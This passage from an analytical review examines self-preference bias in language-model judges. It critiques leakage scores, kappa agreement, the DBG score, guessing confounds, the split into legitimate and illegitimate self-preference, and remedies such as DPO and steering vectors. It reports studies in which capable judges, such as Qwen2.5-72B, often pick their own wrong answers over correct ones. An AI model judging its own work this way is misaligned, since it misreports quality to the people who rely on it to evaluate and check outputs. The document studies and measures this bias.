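By this classification, GPT-5 is a family relative of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested with it.

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions without instruction training so that the copies would not already have another model's style. The three large models then compared these student models in pairs on two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

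Their leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student compared with the other judge. For each student, they take the win rate from its related judge, subtract the average win rate from both judges, and divide by that average. They then average the results for the two students. If each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate, each student's average is 50% and the score is 20%.

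| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-1.5-Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The table averages the two benchmarks. The individual results range from −1.5% to 37.1%, and the high ones all involve Gemini-1.5-Flash. The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that their preferences are so similar that both favour the same one. The score can't distinguish these cases because it only compares the judges with each other. If their preferences are similar, putting both models on a panel of three would give their shared preference a majority.

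Li and colleagues also mixed the model-written training answers with answers from other sources, and found that leakage rose with the share written by the judge. A gold judge could therefore favour another company's model that had learned from the judge's outputs, and this would be hard to predict because most developers do not disclose their training data. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Choosing gold judges by developer excludes models that are obviously related, but not those with hidden connections.

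### Agreement among gold judges

Researchers often report agreement between gold judges as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. It has the same form as the similarity measure above:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance agreement used to calculate kappa depends on how often each judge chooses each side. If two gold judges each favour the same model on 60% of pairs, they would agree on 52% of pairs by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If they agree on 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

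Roytburg and colleagues calculated kappa for the panel of Chen, Wang and colleagues:

| Gold judge | Kappa with GPT-4o-mini | Kappa with DeepSeek-V3 | Kappa with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 0.603 | 0.614 | 0.769 |
| GPT-4o-mini | – | 0.678 | 0.821 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.678 | – | 0.835 |

They cite the last column as evidence that the gold judges mostly agree on the right answer. But each gold judge casts one of the three votes that determine the majority, which inflates its agreement with the result. Three judges who answered by coin toss would each match the majority 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.5.

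The last column also adds little to the other two, because its values can be estimated from the pairwise kappas. If the votes split about evenly between the two answers, those kappas mean that any two gold judges agreed on 80% to 84% of answer pairs. All three then agreed on about 72%, and the other two outvoted Gemini-1.5-Flash on about 12%. This gives Gemini-1.5-Flash a kappa of 0.77 with the majority, which matches the reported value. The same calculation comes within about 0.01 of the reported values for the other two judges. A fairer check would compare each gold judge with people, or with models outside the panel.

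Agreement among the gold judges doesn't show that they are right, either. Three independent judges that are each right about 90% of the time would agree at this rate, and their majority would be right 97% of the time. But less accurate judges that share mistakes could agree just as often. Roytburg and colleagues also warn that the labels may carry biases unrelated to authorship.

### The check against people

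In the 100-pair check by Chen, Wang and colleagues, annotators chose the more helpful of two answers to an AlpacaEval instruction, one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The larger model won 63% of pairs according to the annotators and 66% according to the gold vote. The annotators' choice matched the gold vote on 74% of pairs.

The close win rates are encouraging for a method that uses only the total, but the panel and the annotators still disagreed on 26 items. Those disagreements happened to split almost equally between the two models, so they mostly cancelled out in the total. The panel matched the annotators on 74 items, compared with 63 for always choosing the larger model. With only 100 items, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 65% to 82%. The check also covers only one pair of related models on one dataset, and the panel's votes on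 translation and truthfulness were not compared with annotators' choices. Barzdukas and colleagues checked their own panel on 283 items and found 80.2% agreement overall, but much less where the judge and the gold vote disagreed.

The two win rates imply 54% agreement by chance, so the 74% agreement between the gold vote and the annotators gives a kappa of about 0.43. The gold judges' kappas with one another were higher, at 0.60 to 0.68. The judges may share preferences that people lack, but the annotators' choices may also have been inconsistent, and the kappas come from different sets of pairs. Collecting several human judgments on each pair would help to tell these explanations apart. If people agreed with one another much more often than with the gold vote, that would suggest the judges' shared preferences explain the gap.

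## Subtracting the gold vote from the judge's choices

If a judge chooses its own answer on 55% of items and the gold win rate is 40%, the gap is 15 percentage points. Chen, Wang and colleagues call this gap the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. They derive it from a simple model of how a judge chooses, and the derivation shows what must be true for the gap to measure bias.

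### From quality and bias to a probability

In the model, a judge's score for an answer r is the answer's true quality plus the judge's bias towards it:

S(r) = Q(r) + b(r)

The Bradley–Terry model then turns the difference between two scores into the probability that the judge chooses its own answer:

P(own) = σ(S(own) − S(other))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of −2 gives 0.12.

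Chen, Wang and colleagues assume that the judge has no bias towards the comparison model's answer. The probability then depends on two quantities:

P(own) = σ(δ + b)

The symbol δ (delta) is the quality of the judge's own answer minus the quality of the other, so it is positive when the judge's answer is better. The symbol b is the judge's bias towards its own answer. An unbiased judge has b = 0 and chooses its own answer with probability σ(δ). The DBG score is the average difference between the two:

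DBG score = mean of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

Suppose the two answers are equally good and the judge has a bias of 0.4. The judge chooses its own answer with probability 0.599 instead of 0.500, which adds 9.9 points to the gap. If its own answer is much better, with δ = 2, the same bias raises the probability from 0.881 to 0.917, which adds only 3.6 points. Subtracting the gold figure therefore removes the direct effect of quality but leaves an indirect one, because a judge with the same bias gets a larger score against an equal opponent than against a much weaker one.

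### The small-bias approximation

For a small bias, the sigmoid curve is nearly straight between δ and δ + b, so the difference is roughly the slope of the curve times the bias:

σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) ≈ σ′(δ) × b

The slope σ′(δ) equals σ(δ) × (1 − σ(δ)). It is 0.25 for equal answers and about 0.105 when δ is 2 or −2. Chen, Wang and colleagues then assume that the bias is only weakly correlated with the quality gap, which lets them average the two factors separately:

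DBG score ≈ mean slope × mean bias

On these assumptions, the score is proportional to the judge's average bias. Each assumption may not hold for some judges. For example, with a bias of 4 on equal answers, the approximation gives a gap of 100 points, while the exact formula gives 48.

The second assumption fails if a judge favours itself mainly on close calls, which seems plausible. If the two answers are equally good in half the pairs and the judge's own answer is much better (δ = 2) in the other half, a bias of 0.4 on every pair gives a DBG score of 6.7 points. A bias of 0.8 gives 9.5 points if it affects only the equal pairs and 3.1 if it affects only the unequal ones, although the average bias is 0.4 in all three cases.

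### Scores by training stage, size and reasoning

Chen, Wang and colleagues sampled 500 items from each of three datasets: AlpacaEval, WMT19 (German texts to translate into English) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). They asked for the more truthful answer on TruthfulQA and the more helpful answer on the other two. They capped answers to questions at 200 words to limit any preference for length. Both models in each pair judged the same answers, so one set of gold votes produced a score for each model.

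Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct has a self-choice rate of 52.3% and a gold win rate of 54.5% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so its DBG score is −2.2 points.

The main experiments covered five models, each before and after post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. The next table gives the AlpacaEval scores, in percentage points, when the two versions of a model judged each other's answers.

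| Model | DBG score before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +25.6 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +17.0 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −10.7 | −4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −12.8 | −11.2 |

The paper cites the first row as evidence that post-training does not make self-preference worse. But the score rose for three of the five models, and the two large drops came from models that started with high scores. When the same models judged answers from a different family, the average score was about 4 points before post-training and 7 after. Gemma's score against Llama-3.1-8B rose from −6.0 to +14.6. The opponents had been post-trained too, however, so these figures do not show that post-training increases the bias either.

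Size appears to matter more. When Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B judged each other's answers, the larger model scored 0.4 and the smaller 21.6. Chen, Wang and colleagues also compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the 0.5B model scored 41.7 while the 14B model scored 2.1. The researchers recommend larger models as judges, suggesting that they follow instructions better and assess quality more accurately.

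The pattern is weaker on TruthfulQA, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.2 and the 72B version scored 10.6. Before post-training, the larger model scored higher, 7.7 to 6.3.

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers used three built on Qwen2.5-32B and kept only their final answers, without the reasoning, for comparison with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

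| Judge | Chose its own answer | Gold win rate | DBG score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no special reasoning training) | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are not necessarily less biased. (Their text attributes the 2.6 to the 72B model, but it belongs to the 32B one.) The first two rows differ by 2.2 points, or 11 verdicts out of 500. QwQ-32B's low score is weak evidence of low bias, because with a gold win rate of 92.4% it could not have scored above 7.6.

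Many of the smaller scores are within sampling error. If a judge and the gold vote differ on a quarter of 500 items, the 95% margin of error is about 4.4 points either way. The gold vote also has errors. The published paper's check against human annotators includes two more pairs of models, for which the gold win rates were 1.5 and 2.5 points away from the annotators' figures. Errors of this size could easily produce a score of 2 when the true value is zero, but they are too small to explain a score of 20.

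### A judge that always guesses

The large scores have a different problem, because the model of quality plus bias has no term for a judge's skill. It assumes a 0.5B judge can tell two answers apart as well as a 72B judge can, so any departure from the gold vote counts as bias.

Consider a judge that cannot tell good answers from bad ones and picks at random. It chooses its own answer half the time, whatever the quality, so its expected gap is:

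gap = 0.5 − gold win rate

This judge has no preference for its own writing, but the gap can make it look biased in either direction. If it writes poor answers and has a gold win rate of 10%, its gap is +40 points, and it looks strongly biased towards itself. If it writes excellent answers and has a gold win rate of 90%, its gap is −40 points, and it looks biased against itself.

A judge that guesses only some of the time has the same problem to a lesser degree. If it follows the gold vote on the easy items and guesses on the rest, the gap equals the share of items it guesses on times the difference between 50% and the gold win rate on those items. For example, if it guesses on half the items and the gold win rate on that half is 20%, the gap is 15 percentage points.

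Models that perform a task poorly also tend to judge it poorly. In the experiments of Chen, Wei and colleagues, the correlation between a model's accuracy at a task and its accuracy at judging that task was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.71 in factual knowledge and 0.90 in programming. The models most likely to guess when judging are therefore the ones whose guesses inflate the DBG score.

Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's score seems the most likely to be inflated by random guessing. Guessing would account for its entire score of 41.7 if its gold win rate were 8.3%. If the rate were 15%, guessing would account for 35 points, and the model would have chosen its own answer on 56.7% of items. The paper plots the gold win rate but doesn't give the number. It is probably no higher than 29.8%, the gold win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model sixteen times larger, against the same opponent on the same dataset.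 If so, guessing would produce at least 20.2 points, about half of the smaller model's score, and probably much more.

Roytburg and colleagues later reused the data and found that the 0.5B model gave its own answer an average probability of 49.8% on the items it lost, almost exactly what guessing would produce. When they used other models' losing answers as a control, the 0.5B model showed no self-preference (−0.2 points), while the 14B model still showed 9.2 points. The DBG scores had shown more self-preference in the 0.5B model than in the 14B model.

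The next table applies the guessing test to other AlpacaEval results. The last column gives the score a random judge would get in the same position.

| Judge | Comparison model | Chose its own answer | Gold win rate | DBG score | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | 49.5% | 27.9% | +21.6 | +22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.8% | 18.2% | +25.6 | +31.8 |
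| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.0% | 81.8% | +0.2 | −31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gemma-2-9B-it | 61.0% | 48.6% | +12.4 | +1.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.0% | 51.4% | +14.6 | −1.4 |

The first row is the paper's main example of a small model with a large bias, but a judge guessing at random would have scored nearly the same. The second and third rows compare a model before and after post-training. Post-training raised the model's gold win rate from 18.2% to 81.8%, which alone would move a guessing judge's score from +31.8 to −31.8. The fall in the model's score from 25.6 to 0.2 may therefore reflect better answers and better judging, with no change in bias.

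The last two rows are much stronger evidence of self-preference. The gold judges rated the two models' answers about equally, so guessing would have produced a score close to zero, yet each judge chose its own answers well over half the time. The cause could, however, be a preference for a style that the judge also writes in.

A positive score is also informative when the judge is the better writer, because random guessing would push the score below zero. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had a gold win rate of 64.6% against the 7B version and chose its own answer on 75.2% of items. Its score was therefore +10.6, whereas random guessing would have produced −14.6.

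The same reasoning applies to current models. Ansari and colleagues subtract ranks instead of win rates, comparing the place a judge gives its own answer with the place other judges give it. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own medical answers 2.94 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 2.84 to 3.04). The other judges put Sol's answers near the middle of the eight. If Sol had ranked at random, it would also have put them there on average, so guessing explains almost none of the difference.

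Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* that comparing a judge with a gold standard mixes ability with bias. Before measuring self-preference, they give each judge 100 pairs in which one answer is better by at least 2.5 points on a ten-point scale, and keep only judges that choose correctly on at least 80. This excludes a judge that always guesses. A judge that recognises clear differences but guesses on close pairs would still pass, so the screen alone would not make its DBG score reliable.

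Larger, newer models can guess too. In the story-element experiment by Chae and colleagues, two of the ten judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, used two neighbouring scores for at least 81% of their ratings. Their average ratings for their own selections and for other models' differed by less than 0.1 on the seven-point scale. This small difference doesn't show that they were fair, because a judge that gives nearly everything the same rating would produce it whether or not it was biased. Poor judgement can therefore look like neutrality when researchers compare raw ratings, even though it can look like bias when they subtract a gold win rate.

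### Probabilities on one side and votes on the other

A competent, unbiased judge can also show a gap if researchers measure the two sides differently. Suppose that seven in ten careful readers would prefer the judge's own answer on every item, and the judge accordingly gives it a probability of 0.7. The gold judges assess the answers in the same way, but each prints only the label it considers more likely. The gold vote then goes to the judge's answer every time, and the gold win rate is 100%:

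gap = 0.7 − 1.0 = −0.3

The judge appears to underrate itself by 30 points, although it and the gold judges agree completely about quality.

Measuring both sides the same way removes this error. In the example, comparing probabilities gives 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, and comparing votes gives 1 − 1 = 0. The derivation of the DBG score uses probabilities for both sides, while the experiments by Chen, Wang and colleagues use votes for both.

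Chen, Wei and colleagues also compare two discrete results, the judge's three-way verdict and a checkable solution.

Roytburg and colleagues, like Barzdukas and colleagues, compare the judge's mean probability with a gold win rate, which mixes two kinds of measure. Roytburg and colleagues avoid this mismatch in their main test by comparing the judge's probability for its own answer with its probability for another model's answer.

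Using votes on both sides also has a drawback, because it changes what the DBG score measures. If gold votes always follow quality, a biased judge's vote differs from the gold vote only when the judge's own answer is worse by less than the size of its bias. With a bias of 0.4, the judge reverses the verdict when δ is −0.3 but not when it is −0.5. The score is the share of items in that range, and the slope formula no longer applies.

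A very small bias can therefore produce a very large score if the judge narrowly loses many items, and a strong bias can go undetected if the judge narrowly loses none.

Probabilities on both sides would match the theory better, but not all gold judges provide them. Researchers could instead use the share of gold labels each answer receives. With three gold judges and two orders, an answer that gets five of the six labels would count as 0.83 rather than 1. This would help only where the gold judges disagree or change their verdicts with the order. In the example with the fair judge, all six labels would favour the same answer, so the gap would still be −0.3.

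## Sorting verdicts into legitimate and illegitimate self-preference

A judge that makes 16 mistakes in its own favour and 16 in favour of the comparison model has a gap of zero, and so does a judge that makes no mistakes. The gap subtracts one total from another, so opposite mistakes cancel out. Researchers can separate the two kinds of mistake if they sort items by both the judge's choice and the gold vote.

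### The four cells

| | Gold vote goes to the judge's answer | Gold vote goes to the other answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge chooses its own answer** | Legitimate self-preference | Illegitimate self-preference |
| **Judge chooses the other answer** | Unrecognized merit | Unbiased agreement |

Barzdukas and colleagues name three of these cells (legitimate self-preference, illegitimate self-preference and unbiased agreement) and state that every verdict falls into one of the three. Their notation contains an evident error because it defines both kinds of self-preference as the judge choosing its own answer when the gold vote goes to the comparison model's. That definition is correct only for illegitimate self-preference. For legitimate self-preference, the gold vote must go to the judge's own answer, as they explain in their next sentence.

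The three names also don't cover items where the judge chooses the other answer but the gold vote favors the judge's own. Roytburg and colleagues later called the part of the gap that comes from these items "unrecognized merit".

The cells describe verdicts but not the reasons for them. A judge that always chooses its own answer will make many legitimate choices if it writes well, and a strongly biased judge can still agree with the gold vote when the other answer is far better.

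Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers with these results:

| | Gold vote: own answer | Gold vote: other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge chooses its own** | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| **Judge chooses the other** | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge chooses its own answer in 70% of the 100 comparisons and the gold win rate is 60%, so the gap is 10 percentage points. The 54 legitimate choices count towards both totals, so they cancel. The gap therefore equals the 16 illegitimate choices minus the 6 cases of unrecognized merit.

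If the judge had rejected ten more of its own better answers, there would be 44 legitimate choices and 16 cases of unrecognized merit. It would then choose its own answer 60 times against a gold win rate of 60%, and the gap would be zero. Judged by the gap alone, it would look unbiased, even though it would still make 16 illegitimate choices and would agree with the gold vote on 68 items instead of 78.

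Some language-model judges make more mistakes against themselves than in their own favour. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and explain their answers. Each model then judged its own answers against the others'. The researchers kept only the pairs with exactly one right answer, and only the verdicts that stayed the same when they swapped the order of the two answers.

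DeepSeek-V3 gave itself a win rate of 73%, against a true rate of 66%. The weaker models gave themselves win rates below their true rates, because they often chose another model's answer when their own was right. These cases of unrecognized merit outnumbered their illegitimate choices, which made the gap between the two rates negative, but they could still have made some illegitimate choices.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

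Roytburg and colleagues turn the sorting into a formula with three quantities:

- Acc is the gold win rate.
- ILSP is the judge's mean self-choice probability on the items where the gold vote goes to the other answer.
- LSP is its mean self-choice probability on the items where the gold vote goes to its own.

The judge's overall mean self-choice probability is the average of ILSP and LSP, weighted by how often each kind of item occurs:

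mean self-choice probability = (1 − Acc) × ILSP + Acc × LSP

Subtracting the gold win rate, Acc, gives the gap:

gap = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term comes from the probability the judge gives its own losing answers, and the second from the probability it withholds from its own winning ones. In the 100-item example, counting each choice as a probability of 0 or 1, ILSP is 16/40, or 0.40, and LSP is 54/60, or 0.90. The gap is 0.4 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10, or 10 points as before.

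For a judge that guesses, ILSP and LSP are both 0.5, and the formula gives the same gap as before, 0.5 − Acc.

With probabilities between 0 and 1, the two terms no longer match the counts in the cells, just as a mean self-choice probability can differ from a win rate. A judge that gives each of its losing answers a probability of 0.45 has an ILSP of 0.45 but makes no illegitimate choices.

Roytburg and colleagues argue for studying ILSP rather than the total, in which the judge's skill at the task and its recognition of its own good answers can offset the harm. ILSP avoids this offset, but a high value doesn't prove that a judge favours its own writing, because a judge that guesses at random has an ILSP of 0.5 without favouring any model.

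### Ratios with similar names

Before Roytburg and colleagues published their formula, Chen, Wei and colleagues defined two related measures, the legitimate self-preference ratio and the harmful self-preference propensity. The two ratios have different denominators, so they are not shares of the same total. The next table shows both for the 100-item example.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
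| Illegitimate choices among all items | 16 / 100 | 16% |
| Harmful propensity: illegitimate choices among items the judge lost | 16 / 40 | 40% |
| Legitimate ratio: legitimate choices among all self-choices | 54 / 70 | 77% |
| LSP: legitimate choices among items the judge won | 54 / 60 | 90% |

The harmful propensity is close to ILSP but differs from it in three ways, although Roytburg and colleagues treat the two as the same metric. The harmful propensity counts final verdicts instead of averaging probabilities. It treats a tie as harmless, so a judge whose own answer is wrong can lower its score by declaring a tie when the right verdict was that the other answer was better. It also averages across comparison models, giving each model equal weight however few items it contributes.

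Unlike LSP, the legitimate ratio measures how often the judge is right when it chooses itself, which depends heavily on how well it writes. A judge that always chose its own answer, without reading either one, would have a legitimate ratio equal to its gold win rate, which is 60% in the example. Such a judge would score 97% if it won 97% of its comparisons.

### Wrong answers on checkable tasks

Chen, Wei and colleagues calculated these ratios on their checkable tasks, using the correct solution in place of the gold vote. The tasks were the 500 problems of MATH500, 1,000 randomly chosen multiple-choice questions from MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), and the Python programming tasks of MBPP+.

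The eleven judges were five sizes of Qwen2.5, four Llama 3 models and two Gemma 2 models. All faced the same seven comparison models, ranging from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. This made the judges easier to compare than in several earlier studies, which had given each judge a different set of opponents. In the main experiment, the judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

Models that did better at a task also chose themselves more often, judged more accurately and had higher legitimate ratios. On MATH500, the ratio was 51.8% for Llama-3.2-3B and 97.3% for Qwen2.5-72B. Chen, Wei and colleagues conclude that strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better.

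The judging accuracy supports this conclusion better than the legitimate ratio does. On the MATH500 pairs where exactly one of Qwen2.5-72B and Mistral-7B answered correctly, Qwen judged 98.8% correctly. It chose its own answer in every pair where that answer was wrong, so all of its correct verdicts came from pairs where its answer was right. Its answer was therefore right in at least 98.8% of the pairs. Always choosing itself would have produced a legitimate ratio at least that high, and Qwen's was 99.1%.

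The harmful propensity looks only at the pairs in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right:

| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.7% | 30.1% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5% | 48.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.4% | 52.2% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 34.3% | 73.4% | 44.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.5% | 47.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 63.6% | 46.9% | 39.6% |
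| Qwen2.5-3B | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

When its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own in 86% of cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Chen, Wei and colleagues report that this tendency rises with a model's ability, clearly in mathematics and knowledge and weakly in programming. They call this a potential safety problem, because a capable judge could reject another model's correct answer in favour of its own mistake.

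In mathematics, the trend comes mainly from the Qwen models. Llama-3.3-70B has nearly the same propensity as Llama-3.2-3B, although it is more than twenty times as large. In programming, Llama-3.1-8B has a higher propensity than Llama-3.3-70B. Both families show a clear increase with size only in factual knowledge.

The 86% figure is also based on few items. It averages the propensities for seven comparison models, which were 100% for five of them, 53.3% for GPT-4o and 50.0% for Mistral-Small. When Roytburg and colleagues reproduced the experiment, Qwen2.5-72B was wrong on only 20 MATH500 items and 50 MMLU items. Some comparison models would have contributed only a handful of items, yet each counts for a seventh of the average.

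On MMLU, the choice of comparison model matters more than the choice of judge. Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong answer in 88.0% of cases when the right answer came from Llama-3.2-1B, but in only 12.0% when it came from GPT-4o. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 100.0% and 20.7%. Ten of the eleven judges chose their own wrong answers more often against the small Llama model than against GPT-4o.

A judge's fixed preference for its own text would not vary this much. GPT-4o probably explained its right answers more convincingly than a one-billion-parameter model did, and a judge that relies on the explanation will miss a right answer that is poorly explained. That would be a failure to recognise quality, and it could affect the judgement of any two models' answers.

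The published results also contradict each other for Qwen2.5-72B against Phi-3.5 on MATH500, where the legitimate ratio and the harmful propensity are both 100.0%. The first means that the judge never chose its own wrong answer over a right one, and the second means that it always did. With at most 500 verdicts, rounding cannot explain this, so the two figures must come from different sets of verdicts. The broad patterns may still hold, but calculations that combine the two ratios are unreliable.

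### The same judges measured by probability

Roytburg and colleagues calculated ILSP for the same eleven judges, on the same kinds of task and with the same prompts. They also calculated it for smaller Qwen models on AlpacaEval, using the gold votes of Chen, Wang and colleagues. The next table gives ILSP for the Qwen models. The AlpacaEval figures all come from comparisons with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

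| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | – | – | – | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1% | 53.9% | 50.1% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.7% | 52.8% | 45.0% | 35.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 35.7% | 60.0% | 25.8% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.1% | 67.6% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 62.0% | 25.8% | – |

The increase with size nearly disappears in mathematics and reverses in programming. It also reverses on AlpacaEval, where the 32B model assigned its losing answers less than half the probability that the 0.5B model assigned to its own losing answers. Of these four tasks, only MMLU supports the claim that larger models favor their inferior answers more strongly.

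Part of the difference comes from how the results are averaged. Roytburg and colleagues report separate MATH500 figures for Qwen2.5-72B against six of the comparison models. Weighting those six models equally gives an ILSP of about 65%, compared with 54.1% when every item is weighted equally. Using probabilities instead of verdicts also moves the result towards 50%.

These two changes may not fully explain the results on MBPP+, where the harmful propensity rises from 46.6% for the 3B model to 62.7% for the 72B model while ILSP falls from 50.1% to 25.8%. Until someone explains the difference, the programming results are weak evidence for a trend in either direction.

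### A smaller gap with a higher illegitimate rate

Chen, Wang and colleagues found smaller gaps in larger models, and recommended those models as judges. Chen, Wei and colleagues warn that the most capable models are the least willing to give up a wrong answer. The decomposition explains how both can be true of the same models. Consider two invented judges:

| | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
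| Gold win rate (Acc) | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| ILSP | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| LSP | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Credit for losing answers | 0.10 × 0.80 = 8.0 points | 0.70 × 0.45 = 31.5 points |
| Credit withheld from winning answers | 0.90 × 0.05 = 4.5 points | 0.30 × 0.40 = 12.0 points |
| Gap | 3.5 points | 19.5 points |

The strong judge gives its losing answers a much higher probability than the weak judge does, but it has few losing answers, so its gap is less than a fifth of the weak judge's. The weak judge's ILSP is below one half, but its gap is still large because it loses 70% of its comparisons.

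The total matters for ranking models accurately over a whole benchmark. If each probability is the chance of an actual choice, the strong judge makes 80 illegitimate choices in 1,000 items and the weak judge makes 315. ILSP matters when a model is used to check its own work, since the aim is to catch the cases where it was wrong. The strong judge would pass over the better answer in four out of five of those cases.

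Mahbub and Feng found a real case of this reversal. DeepSeek-V3 was a more accurate judge than Llama 4 Scout overall, but on items where its own answer was wrong, it was less accurate than both Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick. The three larger judges all lost much of their accuracy on such items.

A model can have a high ILSP without being biased toward its own answers, because a model that makes a mistake in answering a question will probably repeat it when judging the answers. The repeated mistake would lead it to choose its own wrong answer, and it might choose another model's wrong answer just as often.

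### Reasoning before the verdict

If judges keep their wrong answers because they decide too quickly, time to reason should help. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this with five of the judges in three conditions. In the first, the judge printed only its verdict. In the second, it reasoned step by step before giving its verdict, using about 160 tokens on average for MATH500. In the third, they replaced the judge with a DeepSeek-R1 version of a similar model, which was trained to reason at length and used about 980 tokens. The next table gives the mean harmful propensity of the five judges.

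| Reasoning before the verdict | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 65.9% | 52.2% |
| Step by step | 29.3% | 54.1% | 32.0% |
| At length, by a reasoning model | 21.7% | 48.8% | 11.1% |

The harmful propensity fell on all three tasks, and most in mathematics and programming, where a judge can find an error by working through the solution. The comparison between the first two rows is more reliable than comparisons with the last row, because the same models judged the same answers in both. The reasoning models in the last row also wrote their own answers, so that row covers a different set of mistakes.

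The published results for reasoning cover only pairs in which the judge's own answer lost. The harmful propensity would also fall if reasoning made the judge declare more ties or choose the other answer more often across all pairs. Ruling this out would require showing that the judges still recognised when their own answers were better. Roytburg and colleagues later found a less consistent benefit from reasoning when they compared judgements of a model's own losing answers with judgements of other models' losing answers.

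### Scoring a remedy on every cell

A remedy that made a judge always choose the other answer would eliminate illegitimate self-preference, but it would also reverse every legitimate choice of the judge's own answer. The steering experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues came close to this result, which is visible only because they reported more than one cell.

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations of a layer while the model runs. It changes the model's behaviour without retraining. Barzdukas and colleagues made vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their judge of news summaries, in two ways:

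- For the contrastive vectors, they recorded the activations on examples with biased verdicts and on examples with unbiased ones. They averaged each group over the last ten tokens and subtracted the biased average from the unbiased one.
- For the optimised vectors, they took illegitimate choices in which Llama had been especially confident. They then adjusted the vector in 20 small steps to make the comparison model's summary more likely and Llama's own less likely.

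They made each kind once with prompts that hid the authors (unaware) and once with prompts that named them (aware). They also tested two simpler remedies. The first was a prompt that warned the judge about its bias and told it to choose its own answer only if that answer was objectively better. The second was training the judge to match the gold votes using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give one response than another.

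The next table gives the share of verdicts that each remedy reversed. A good remedy has a high figure in the first column and low figures in the next two. The last column applies these rates to the earlier 100-item example, in which the judge agreed with the gold vote on 78 items. It leaves out the six cases of unrecognized merit, because the paper gives no results for that cell. Those cases could add at most six to any figure.

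| Remedy | Illegitimate self-preference | Unbiased agreement | Legitimate self-preference | Correct verdicts in the example (78 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 88% | 100% | 3 |
| DPO | 49% | 8% | 11% | 78 |
| Optimised vector, aware | 23% | 83% | 78% | 20 |
| Contrastive vector, aware | 97% | 20% | 93% | 39 |
| Optimised vector, unaware | 97% | 50% | 47% | 56 |
| Contrastive vector, unaware | 97% | 23% | 87% | 41 |

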